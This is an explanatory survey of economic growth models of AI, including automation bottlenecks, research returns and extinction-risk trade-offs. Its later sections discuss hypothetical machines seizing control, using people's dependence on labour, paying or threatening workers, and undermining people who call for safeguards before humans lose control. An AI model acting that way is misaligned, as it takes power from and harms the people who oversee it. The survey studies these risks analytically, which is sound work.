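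The outcome in the third version depends on a number Jones and Tonetti call Φ, which measures how much further growth a given increase in output eventually causes through investment and research. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. They estimate Φ at 0.95 in the first simulation and 2.06 in the second. With Φ at 0.95 and a population growing by 1 percent a year, growth slowly approaches 0.95/(1 − 0.95) = 19 percent a year.

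That first estimate is very close to the threshold. Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula for Φ is (0.5 + 1.43 × the automation rate)/3, with the rate in percent. Φ reaches 1 when machines take over 1.75 percent of the remaining tasks a year, and the figure from ChatGPT is 1.7 percent. Whether this version ends in an explosion therefore depends on a difference much smaller than the likely error. In the January draft, Φ was above 1. The conclusion that growth changes slowly for decades is more reliable because it holds on either side of the threshold.

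The results differ much more between the two columns than between drafts. Growth of 13 percent in 2040 would be far outside historical experience. Jones and Tonetti regard the two cases as extremes and think the real transition is likely to be a mixture. Their phrase "remarkably slow" fits the first column, but the second is slow only compared with forecasts of a takeoff within a few years.

### Whether old bottlenecks will hold

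Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the model as a way to measure past automation but doubts it will persuade people who expect AI to transform the economy. A growth economist ten years ago would have recognized all its building blocks, and its parameters come mostly from data that predate the recent progress in AI. Better AI might change those parameters, for example by helping scientists find and combine earlier work, which would lower β, or choose more promising experiments.

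Coey responded to the January draft. The faster simulation, which appeared less than three weeks later, deals with part of the objection by letting machines improve much more quickly than they have in the past, but it leaves σ, λ and β unchanged.

Coey also expects firms to direct innovation at the bottlenecks, whereas in the model new ideas improve machines at all tasks by the same proportion. Firms would have a strong incentive to do this. When σ is 0.3, if two tasks start with equal spending and the output of one falls to a tenth of the other's, spending on that task rises to more than 200 times spending on the other. But firms have always had this incentive, and the historical automation rate already includes its effects. The argument supports faster automation in future only if AI also makes the bottlenecks easier to remove.

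Another suggestion is to add digital workers, AI systems that can do a whole job and whose number grows through investment. In the model, they would count as capital that is very productive at tasks people now do, so the model's structure would stay mostly the same, but automation could be much faster than 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks a year.

Bayesian Investor disagrees with Jones and Tonetti about this. He expects robots that can do general work about as well as people by around 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. He thinks σ stops mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labor. This is true of σ between tasks that machines can do equally well, since firms can add machines wherever output lags. But he expects the next weak links to be things like energy, and how well the economy can replace energy with other inputs would still matter.

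Jones and Tonetti's examples of hard tasks include caring for a dementia patient through the night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. Jones also mentions self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a driverless car won a desert race in 2005. The example shows how long the last part of a task can take to automate after the first impressive demonstration, though one slow technology is not enough to establish the pace of the next.

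Past estimates of σ remain informative about an economy where people still do essential work, but they cannot be used to predict how long people will keep doing it. The optimists and the economists disagree here mainly about how fast machines will take over the remaining tasks.

### How quickly research gets harder

The other source of disagreement is AI's effect on research. In his San Francisco Fed talk *AI in Research & Development*, Benjamin Jones suggests that this could be AI's most important economic effect.

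The standard estimates of progress per researcher come from Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They divided the growth rate of technology by the number of effective researchers, which they calculated as research spending divided by the wages of highly educated workers. In the American economy as a whole, the number of effective researchers has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has not increased, so progress per researcher has fallen by about 5 percent a year.

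The parameter β equals the annual fall in progress per researcher divided by the annual growth of technology. For the economy, the fall is 5 percent and the growth is about 1.6 percent, so β is roughly 3. If λ is 1, λ/β is about 1/3.

For computer chips, Bloom and his coauthors found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Progress per researcher has fallen by almost 7 percent a year, faster than in the economy as a whole. But the number of transistors grew by about 35 percent a year, so each percent of improvement made the next one only slightly harder. This implies that β is about 0.2 and λ/β is about 5.

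Software seems to be in between. Researchers at Epoch AI have estimated λ/β at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for image-recognition software. These estimates measure how fast programs improve without more computing power.

The next table shows why the differences matter. It assumes that machines do all the research, that research input rises in proportion to the technology, and that λ is 1. The second assumption is a reasonable approximation for software running on a fixed number of chips, because if a program needs half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many copies.

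| Technology | λ/β | Time each doubling takes, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 1/3 | 4 times as long |
| Chess software | 0.8 | 19% longer |
| Image-recognition software | 1.4 | 18% shorter |
| Computer chips | 5 | 43% shorter |

Progress accelerates in this setting if λ/β is above 1. For image recognition, if the first doubling took a year, all later doublings together would take less than five more years. For chess, progress would slow only gradually. At the economy-wide figure, progress would quickly fade without a growing supply of researchers or machines from elsewhere, so Trammell and Korinek doubt that automated research would transform the economy by itself.

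The figures are not directly comparable because they measure technology in different units. Doubling total factor productivity doubles what the economy can make from the same inputs, but doubling the number of transistors on a chip does not make it twice as useful. If a chip's usefulness rose with the square root of its transistor count, its measured progress would halve, β would double and λ/β would fall to 2.5. Chip research also benefits from advances in materials and equipment that other industries pay for, so its own returns may be lower than they look.

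The high value for chips is therefore good evidence that progress in computing hardware can continue for a long time if research input keeps growing. It does not show that economic growth would explode if machines did all chip research, because chips are a small part of the economy and making more of them requires factories, electricity and people to provide both.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* treats software, chip technology and chip production as separate feedback loops. It puts the probability that each could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. In the table's terms, the software figure amounts to about a 50 percent chance that λ/β is above 1. The software loop could also run fastest, since new programs can run on existing hardware.

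### Feedback between technologies

A feedback loop too weak to accelerate progress alone can do so in combination with others. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive. Higher output also pays for more research everywhere. Growth explodes if these two kinds of feedback together are stronger than diminishing returns.

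For example, suppose a 10 percent improvement in software leads to enough extra research to improve it by another 8 percent. That leads to another 6.4 percent, and so on, so progress fades. But suppose the original improvement also makes chips 5 percent better, which allows enough extra research to improve software by another 2.5 percent. The two effects together improve software by 10.5 percent, slightly more than the original 10 percent. Progress therefore accelerates, although it would have faded in either sector alone.

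Davidson and colleagues calibrate a simple simulation to recent trends in AI. In it, a Type II explosion follows within six years if machines do all software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, the same result takes about 40 years, even if machines improve as fast as computers.

Davidson and colleagues start their model when machines already do all software research, while Jones and Tonetti start theirs in 2020, before full automation. Jones and Tonetti also use a single stock of ideas with β at 3, so an AI company that doubles the efficiency of its software faces the same rising difficulty as the whole economy, even though the estimates for software are much more favorable. Coey also objects to this, because it rules out AI that improves itself faster than other technologies improve.

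The six-year result depends at least as heavily on the assumption of complete automation. Davidson and colleagues find that the result still holds despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers, they add that an explosion of machine intelligence could greatly boost the rest of the economy if firms deploy it widely.

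### Experiments and parallel work

Research requires experiments as well as thinking, even when no human task remains. AI researchers need computing power to test new training methods, and drug companies need laboratories and patients. The formula for unlimited software also applies to research. If thinking accounts for half the cost of research and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between thinking and experiments is 0.5, unlimited thinking only doubles research input. If σ is 0.3, it raises research input by about 35 percent.

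Better software could relieve this bottleneck by reducing the compute needed to train models, and so to run experiments. If small tests predict how large models will behave, researchers can run more and more of them on the same chips. But if a new method has to be tested on the largest model of the day, the compute needed for each experiment may not fall, because the largest models keep growing.

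Running more researchers at once also has diminishing returns, which λ measures. Multiplying the number of researchers by 100 makes progress 100 times as fast if λ is 1, but only ten times as fast if λ is 0.5. Copies of the same AI might all try the same obvious idea, and some experiments must wait for the results of others. Faster researchers avoid part of this problem because they can do successive steps more quickly.

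Historical data are more informative about the ratio λ/β than about λ itself. When research input grows steadily, technology in the long run grows λ/β times as fast, so an economy with λ at 1 and β at 3 looks much like one with λ at 0.5 and β at 1.5. The two would respond differently to a sudden 100-fold increase in researchers. Progress would initially be 100 times as fast in the first economy and 10 times as fast in the second, though in both, technology would eventually be 100^(1/3), or about 4.6, times as advanced as it would otherwise have been. Economists can therefore use estimates of λ/β to predict roughly how much an increase in research will eventually advance technology, but not how quickly.

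### Automated research in late 2026

AI companies increasingly use AI in their own research. In September 2026, OpenAI described how it does this, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026). In October 2025, the company had set goals of developing an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Results on individual tasks also show rapid progress. Jones notes in the slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, did better than any human on the company's two-hour coding exam. Bayesian Investor cites measurements by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, that show AI can complete longer and longer tasks.

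Neither result measures the share of research that machines do, which is a necessary input to the growth models. Suppose a company's AI agents could complete 25 percent of its short research tasks one year and 50 percent the next. The share left for people would have fallen by a third. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines take on 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year in American business and about 4 percent in the computer industry. The comparison would be rough, because a task that an agent completes half the time still needs a person to check it. But a change that fast would be evidence against assuming that AI companies will automate their research at the historical pace.

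An average success rate could also hide weak links. If every project needed two kinds of work, and agents succeeded 90 percent of the time at one but only 20 percent at the other, the second would limit overall progress. Even if agents succeeded at every task of a few hours, longer projects would remain, and somebody would still have to decide which ones to pursue.

Machine labor is not free either. Using $1,000 worth of AI a day would cost $250,000 per researcher over 250 working days. At that level of spending, the supply of computing power would matter. Models in which machines are so plentiful that only the human tasks limit research would then be a poor fit.

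AI can also speed up research just by saving scientists time. If every researcher works 45 hours a week, and AI frees seven of those hours for more research, research input rises by about 18 percent. With λ at 1 and β at 3, technology would at first advance 18 percent faster, and its level would eventually be about 6 percent higher than without AI. Even that gain requires experiments to keep up with the additional ideas.

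## What growth theorists said about the dangers of AI

The models in the previous sections treat AI as capital that does whatever its owners want. In 2015, Nordhaus was the first of the three sets of authors to discuss what might happen if it didn't, though he kept the discussion separate from his model.

### Nordhaus on machines as adversaries

Nordhaus argued from the history of weapons that whoever invents one has an advantage at first, but that even the most closely held secrets eventually spread, as they did with machine guns and nuclear weapons. He therefore expected the developers of superintelligence to end up sharing it with their military, commercial and political rivals. He added, citing the documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that governments would probably be among the first to abuse it.

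Nordhaus also counted the machines themselves among the adversaries. Human morality and law have changed greatly over the past thousand years, at the speed of human thought. Superintelligent machines could develop their own ethics, laws and punishments many times faster, and he worried that their sense of justice might not resemble ours. He compared this to theologians asking whether a powerful God is just by human standards.

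In the January 2017 revision, Nordhaus kept the machines on the list but replaced the passage about their sense of justice with one about an arms race between rival superintelligent powers. He called it "super-naïve" to rely on a rule like Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids robots to harm people, because a single unethical designer could release a machine without it. The emphasis moved from machines developing their own values to people building them without safeguards.

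In an online discussion of Nordhaus's paper, one reader said that no other top economist seemed to have acknowledged existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe.

Both versions also say that people would need a team of humans to work out how to protect them from machines. Nordhaus put defense spending at about 5 percent of output and thought it might rise much higher, so at least one human occupation would survive the singularity. This fits poorly with his model, because labor's share could not fall to zero if human defenders kept earning 5 percent of output. Machines that were better than people at everything would also be better at defense, so people would keep these jobs only if nobody trusted the machines to do them.

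Hostile machines would also undermine Nordhaus's result that average income keeps rising during the "euthanasia of the laboring classes", because people might no longer own the capital. He lists "those who control the intelligent machines before they take over" among the possible winners, but doesn't discuss who would receive the income afterward. This can't be worked out from his equations, because they give the same growth path whether people or machines control the capital.

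### Why the models had no place for catastrophe

Aghion and colleagues represent superintelligence as a productivity term that can become infinite. Their equations don't include the machines' goals or who controls them, and none of their objections to a growth explosion concerns loss of control.

In the early version of their survey, Trammell and Korinek called an AI-induced existential catastrophe "the most transformative macroeconomic possibility of all" and the subject most conspicuously absent from the literature. They thought economists had left it out because standard models have no obvious mechanism by which automation or better machines could endanger anyone. Economists had found only two ways for AI to slow growth, lower saving and weaker incentives to innovate, and these have little to do with machines taking control of the world.

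Trammell and Korinek suggested two ways economics could still help. One is to treat safety as a public good. A company that makes its AI safer pays the full cost, while most of the benefit goes to other people, including future generations, so companies will do too little. Economists already have methods for such problems from their work on climate change.

The other suggestion is to look at labor's share of income. If the economy still needs human work, people could "impoverish any robot overlords by going on strike". The worrying models are those in which capital can grow, do research and improve itself without people.

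In the task model, how much a strike would reduce output depends partly on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 0.5, machines do 90 percent of the tasks and there are 100 units of capital per worker, a strike by 90 percent of workers would reduce output by 83 percent, and a strike by all of them would reduce it to zero. If σ is 2, machines do half the tasks and there are 1,000 units of capital per worker, a strike by all workers would reduce output by only 6 percent.

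But a strike would require billions of people to cooperate, and the machines could pay or threaten some of them to keep working. It also wouldn't help against an AI that caused a catastrophe quickly or by mistake, or against people who used AI as a weapon. A high labor share therefore offers some protection against machines that try to run the economy, but much less against other dangers.

In the 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek cover dangerous AI in a paragraph of the conclusion. They observe that both those who worry about existential risk and those who doubt it use AI's potential to raise growth as a rough measure of its potential to do harm, and they consider this reasonable. They then separate two risks:

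- If AI automates only research, its abilities could increase rapidly without much sign of it in economic statistics.
- If AI automates physical production, it can act on the material world without human help.

The difference matters partly because of the earlier argument about strikes. An AI that does only research still depends on people to build chips and supply electricity. Once machines can do that work too, people lose their bargaining power.

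### Growth against the chance of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones puts extinction directly into a growth model. He asks how long a society should use an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all. A journal published the paper in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*.

In the simplest version, each year of use raises consumption at a rate g of 10 percent and carries a probability δ of 1 percent that humanity dies out. All the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors enjoy the higher consumption forever. If today's consumption is 1 and death has a utility of zero, the best number of years, T, maximizes

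e^(−δT) × u(e^(gT)).

The first term is the probability of survival, and the second is the utility of the consumption that survivors get.

The solution depends on how much a year of life is worth compared with a year of consumption. Jones values a year of life at about $250,000 and puts annual consumption at about $40,000, so the ratio, v, is about 6. The risk from another year of AI is equivalent to losing δ × v, or 6 percent of consumption. The gain is 10 percent, so another year is worthwhile. People should stop using AI when v reaches g/δ, which is 10.

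As people get richer, v rises, because an extra dollar matters less to them and they have a better life to lose. How fast v rises depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, utility and v both equal 6 + log c, where c is consumption. v then reaches 10 only when log c is 4, which requires consumption to rise 55-fold. That takes 40 years and involves a 33 percent chance of extinction.

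With γ at 2, utility is 7 − 1/c and v is 7c − 1. Consumption then has to rise by only 57 percent for v to reach 10, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4 percent chance of extinction. The table also shows the largest one-time risk worth taking for infinite consumption, calculated from the same utility functions.

| Curvature (γ) | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk | Largest acceptable risk for infinite consumption |
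|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | Anything below 100% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% | 14% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% | 8% |

The last column differs so much because utility has an upper limit when γ is above 1. With γ at 2, people today have a utility of 6, and even the infinite consumption of a Type II explosion can raise it only to 7, so the gamble is worthwhile only if the chance of survival is above 6/7. Even with γ at 1, the 40-year gamble raises expected utility by only about 12 percent.

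Jones also notes that rich and poor people would disagree about the gamble. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5 and would accept an annual extinction risk of up to 4 percent to start using the AI. Someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and would accept only about 0.8 percent. Both would face the same extinction risk, so no single policy would suit them.

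The main exception to this caution is AI that helps people live longer. Additional years of life lose value more slowly than additional consumption. If AI doubled everyone's remaining lifespan, people who cared only about their life expectancy would accept a one-time extinction risk of up to 50 percent. Jones finds that large risks can be acceptable in this case even if people give a lot of weight to the future. But the argument holds only if AI produces very large medical advances, and it would be weaker if safer systems could provide most of them.

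### A risk that comes from outside the model

Jones describes the extinction rates he uses as "completely made up", but his results depend heavily on them. If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, another year of AI costs 12 percent of consumption and adds only 10 percent, so people should stop immediately, whatever the value of γ in the table. The same holds for any annual risk above about 1.7 percent. Markus Academy (2023), a summary of an earlier talk by Jones, also notes that the simple model requires someone to calibrate the risk.

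A second model in the paper avoids this by calculating how much risk people would be willing to take. That is useful for comparing people's values, but it doesn't measure the size of the risk.

The simple model also can't show whether fast progress is more dangerous than slow progress, because its results depend only on the ratio of growth to risk. If AI doubled both g and δ, people would use it for half as long and end up with the same consumption and the same total risk. Faster progress would be more dangerous if safety research needs time, but modeling that would require δ to depend on the speed of progress.

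Delay could also be dangerous. Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner on a "time of perils", when people are advanced enough to face high risks but not rich enough to spend what is needed to reduce them. Stopping growth then could prolong the danger. Trammell and Korinek also warn that excessive caution may raise long-term risk by delaying beneficial technology.

Others have tried to extend the model. The post *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs* summarizes the paper for non-economists and adds the option of a pause. Its author corrected the code in August 2025 because it had missed some cases in which pausing was the best choice. Another post, *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, points out that the analysis assumes society can make a collective decision about AI, which it calls "a big if". A company that expects its competitors to continue cannot remove the risk by stopping, so it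 may continue even if everyone would prefer a general halt.

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, tries to derive the danger from the AI's incentives instead of assuming a probability. In this model, a superintelligence that wants to acquire wealth does not take everything. One reason is that it has what economists call an encompassing interest, like a ruler who takes part of everyone's output and so benefits from keeping them productive.

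Like the argument about strikes, this reasoning is weaker if machines can easily replace what people produce. In the example where a complete strike reduces output by 6 percent, the AI would lose little by getting rid of people and might gain more from using their land and energy. An AI with goals other than wealth could also behave differently.

### How much to spend on safety

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones takes AI development as given and asks how much to invest in making it safer. Jones starts from Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to deal with a disease that had a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent. Jones thinks the risk from AI could easily be as large.

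Putting a dollar value on life leads to a similar conclusion. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the risk arrives within two decades, that could justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year, provided the spending is effective. This calculation gives no weight to future generations.

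The formal model has a single 1 percent risk of extinction, which arrives after ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of this risk, and a full year's GDP would eliminate half of that avoidable part. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the ten years. This adds up to 1.58 years' GDP and eliminates two thirds of the avoidable risk, so the total risk falls from 1 to 0.67 percent.

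However, that result is inconsistent with the paper's own value of life. Jones calculates that eliminating all the avoidable risk would be worth about 60 percent of one year's GDP. Spread over ten years, that is 6 percent a year, so it cannot be worth paying 15.8 percent a year to eliminate two thirds of the risk. The inconsistency seems to arise because the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but the cost of safety in ten-year periods, which makes safety look a tenth as expensive as it is.

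The table compares Jones's results with what the same equations give if both sides use the same units.

| Assumption | Best annual spending according to Jones | With consistent units |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 1% risk | 15.8% of GDP | 0 |
| 0.5% risk | 8.3% | 0 |
| 2% risk | 23.2% | 0 |
| Spending can eliminate only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0 |
| The risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0 |
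| People also value one future generation | 29.5% | About 5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions and extinction risks between 0 and 2 percent. Recommended spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was zero in about a third of the simulations. When he allowed risks of up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent. These figures have the same problem with units.

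Large safety spending can still be reasonable after the correction. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. The best amount is about 8 percent of GDP a year for a 5 percent risk and 15.8 percent for a 10 percent risk. In a survey Jones cites, the median AI researcher put the existential risk at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. The case for spending a lot therefore depends on whether these researchers are roughly right, or on how much people care about future generations.

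The result also depends on how effective the first safety projects are. The baseline assumes that spending 1 percent of a year's GDP eliminates only about 0.7 percent of the avoidable risk. If some cheap and effective projects still lack funding, the first spending could eliminate much more. Nobody has measured how much it would eliminate, so this assumption is as uncertain as the extinction risk.

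In slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones suggests a more modest sum, a third of 1 percent of American GDP, which is about $100 billion, or roughly $300 per person. At a value of $10 million per life, a year of this spending is worthwhile if it reduces everyone's risk of death by 0.003 percentage points. The baseline assumptions imply a reduction of only about 0.001 points, so even this spending would be justified only if the risk were higher or the projects were more effective.

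Jones also asks whether governments should tax AI chips and use the money to subsidize safety. The reason is that AI companies do not bear most of the risk they create, whatever the right amount of safety spending is.

### How weak links could speed up the risks

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks. Machines have to take over nearly all the tasks that hold the economy back before growth accelerates, but someone may need to break only one link to do serious damage. His examples are a bad actor who uses an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

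The task model supports the first half of this comparison and shows how large the difference can be. Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks and σ is 0.5. If AI makes one task infinitely productive, output rises by 1 percent. If an attack reduces one task to a hundredth of its normal level, output falls by half. With σ at 2, the same attack would reduce output by only about 2 percent. A low σ therefore makes the economy more vulnerable to sabotage, even though it also protects against a sudden takeoff.

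The damage would be smaller if people could repair the broken link quickly or move workers and machines to it. Attackers face weak links too. To cause a pandemic, they would have to design, make and release a virus, and an AI that only writes software might not help with the laboratory work. Jones's argument is therefore most convincing for attacks in which programming skill is the main thing the attacker lacks. The argument covers misuse by people. In his slides, Jones treats a superintelligence that acts on its own as a separate danger, which he compares to the arrival of an alien spaceship.

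Slow benefits would also reduce the risk worth accepting. In the simple model from *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI that adds 10 percentage points to annual growth justifies an extinction risk of up to about 1.7 percent a year at today's value of life. In the slower of Jones and Tonetti's two simulations, growth rises by only about 0.3 percentage points by 2040, which would justify an annual risk of 0.05 percent.

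## What the models imply for arguments about AI risk

People who argue about AI risk use growth models to support four claims: that explosive growth is possible, that bottlenecks would make a takeoff slow, that warning signs would appear in the economy, and that a vanishing labor share would weaken most people's influence over institutions. The models support the first claim fairly well, but the other three need premises from outside growth theory.

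### What a possible explosion says about a likely one

In 2021, Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, used growth models to argue that AI could plausibly cause explosive growth this century, which he defined as world output growing by at least 30 percent a year. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use the same threshold for AI that works as intended in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). They cite two of the three central works on growth and AI to show that standard models allow even infinite output.

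The models counter the objection that explosive growth contradicts economics. The only unusual assumption they need is that machines can replace people in nearly all production or research. The other assumptions, such as those about saving and depreciation, can be the textbook ones. But growth models contain no evidence about whether AI will be able to replace people to that extent.

Suppose someone sees a 40 percent chance that machines will be able to do all work this century, and a 10 percent chance that growth would explode if they could. The overall chance of an explosion is 4 percent. If this person studies the models and raises the second number to 50 percent, the overall chance rises to 20 percent. The 40 percent should not change, because the models assume such machines exist.

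Some people also appeal to economic history. Trammell and Korinek point out that the equations for an automated economy, with people in place of machines, also describe the distant past. In Michael Kremer's 1993 model, more output supports more people, who have more ideas, which raise output again. Growth therefore accelerates, as it did for most of human history. David Roodman fitted a model of world output whose median projection reaches infinity in 2047.

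The feedback between output and population broke down when richer families began to have fewer children. Machines could restore it, since investment can increase their number. But a projection that relies on this already assumes the automation it is supposed to predict. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo compares forecasting AI from output trends to forecasting fossil fuel use from global temperatures.

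Mainstream forecasts do not predict explosive growth. The National (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs has raised its long-term growth forecast to 2.5 percent, from 1.75 percent before the pandemic. The World Bank expects the world economy's potential growth to slow to about 2.2 percent a year this decade, according to Digital Watch's *World Bank says AI may reshape global growth trajectory* (2026). But forecasts like these usually describe the most likely outcome rather than an average over possible outcomes. A forecaster who saw a 95 percent chance of 2.5 percent growth and a 5 percent chance of 30 percent growth could still publish 2.5 percent, though the average would be 3.9 percent.

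### Whether bottlenecks make a takeoff slow

In writing about AI risk, a takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects to transforming the world. A slow takeoff would give people more time to notice problems and fix them. Weak links limit growth, so they seem to make a slow takeoff more likely, but this depends on what one measures.

In his 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how much a machine would gain by using its intelligence to improve its own design, and argued that the returns could be high enough for an intelligence explosion. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano instead measured takeoff speed by world output. He calls a takeoff slow if output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one year.

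An economy that doubles in four years grows 19 percent a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be fast by historical standards. Kokotajlo quotes Christiano as comparing a slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution, "but 10x-100x faster."

Even most Type II explosions are slow by Christiano's measure. In the earlier example where machines do all the research, output is proportional to technology, A, and the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^m. A doubling of output that takes D years therefore starts D/(1 − 2^(−m)) years before output becomes infinite.

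| Feedback (m) | Start of the four-year doubling, in years before infinite output | Start of the one-year doubling | Years between the end of one and the start of the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.3 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 3.4 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 60 | 15 | 41 |

The takeoff is slow whenever m is 2 or less, which includes every value in the earlier table of explosion dates. This is mainly because the equations are smooth, so growth has to pass 19 percent on its way to 100 percent. Growth could skip the intermediate rates if machines suddenly became able to do all work. The models take the speed of that change as given, so they cannot be used to determine whether a takeoff would be slow.

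The fourth example by Aghion and colleagues, in which intelligence explodes first, shows how far the two measures can diverge. Suppose half of all tasks are cognitive, σ is 0.5, and productivity in cognitive tasks initially grows by 2 percent a year and becomes infinite after 50 years. Productivity in physical tasks and the total amounts of labor and capital stay the same, but workers and machines can move between tasks.

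| Year | Cognitive productivity | Its growth rate | Output | Output growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 1 | 1% |
| 25 | 2 | 4% | 1.4 | 1.7% |
| 45 | 10 | 20% | 2.3 | 4.8% |
| 49 | 50 | 100% | 3.1 | 12% |
| 50 | Infinite | Infinite | 4 | None afterward |

Output in this economy rises by 65 percent in the last four years and never doubles within four, so there is no takeoff by Christiano's measure. By Yudkowsky's measure, the takeoff is as extreme as it can be. Physical bottlenecks hold back output but don't slow the growth of intelligence. To conclude that intelligence would also grow slowly, one has to argue that AI research has its own bottlenecks, such as the computing power needed for experiments.

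Bottlenecks in production would delay an AI that needs factories, power plants and robots to carry out its plans, but not one that can do harm by persuading people or breaking into computers.

Kokotajlo imagines a government building an AI with human-level abilities that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. At that price it could replace hardly any workers. If a typical worker costs $50 an hour, the price would have to halve almost eight times before the AI could compete. But the price would not stop it from advising a government or undermining the people who call for stronger safeguards. Output could then still be growing gradually after people had lost control.

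Kokotajlo would define takeoff speed by the conditions that matter for safety. By his definition, a takeoff is slow if smaller failures come before catastrophic ones, people take the risks seriously, and many projects, rather than a few, have capable AI. These conditions are harder to measure than output. Growth models also cover little of this, so economists' evidence on bottlenecks cannot show that the conditions will hold.

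### Whether the economy would give warning

Nordhaus expected decades of warning because, in his model, capital's share of income rises long before growth takes off. Trammell and Korinek doubt that this applies if the change starts in research. They note that theories of a research-led singularity predict "minimal advance warning in conventional economic indicators". Flat productivity is then weak evidence against such a theory and no evidence for it.

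Kokotajlo argues that even if growth accelerates, it could do so too late to be useful, after the "point of no return" when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. New abilities usually appear first in very expensive systems. Raising world output requires cheap systems, new products and factories, and time for firms to adopt the technology. Gaining political or military power might require less. Kokotajlo's example is Hernán Cortés, who conquered Mexico in two years.

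As the table above indicates, if firms needed five years to put each improvement in cognitive productivity to use, output would be growing by less than 5 percent a year when intelligence became infinite. That would be unusually fast for a rich country, but it would look like a strong boom, and people would have little reason to think the singularity was only days or weeks away.

Kokotajlo's larger example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world output was still close to its old trend and did not clearly accelerate until around 1850. The example shows that power can shift without an acceleration in world output. It is weaker as evidence about warning signs, because the people Europeans conquered could see what was happening without output statistics. Kokotajlo also says the arguments are inconclusive and that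 growth could speed up years before the point of no return.

An acceleration in output would therefore be a reasonable warning sign, but it would be a mistake to take its absence as reassurance. Measures of what AI systems can do, and of how much AI research they do without people, would probably change earlier.

### The interest-rate test

Financial markets might give an earlier signal because prices depend on what investors expect. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish propose looking at real interest rates, or interest rates adjusted for inflation. The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect all available information.

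People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Both expectations should therefore raise the real interest rate. In the simplest model,

real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth + annual risk of extinction,

where γ, as in Jones's model of extinction risk, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If impatience is 1 percent, γ is 1 and people expect 2 percent growth, the rate is 3 percent. If they are certain of 30 percent growth, it is 31 percent. A 5 percent annual risk of extinction adds 5 percentage points.

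Stock prices are a poorer guide because faster growth raises future profits but also the interest rate investors use to discount them, and extinction would make shares worthless.

In their academic paper, Chow and colleagues tested whether growth and interest rates move together. They used inflation-linked government bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, which pay a real return directly. For other countries, they subtracted professional inflation forecasts from ordinary bond yields, using surveys covering 89 countries over about 30 years. They found that higher expected growth went with higher long-term real rates. When they wrote their original essay, real interest rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong.

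The data cover ordinary differences in growth, so applying the result to 30 percent growth is a large extrapolation. The test is also much better at ruling out certainty than at ruling out a substantial risk. The next table applies the simple model above to two cases. In the first, growth jumps from 2 to 30 percent a year after 20 years, and in the second, humanity dies out before a 30-year bond matures.

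| Probability that investors give the event | Rise in the 30-year real rate from explosive growth, in percentage points | Rise from extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 6.2 | 7.7 |

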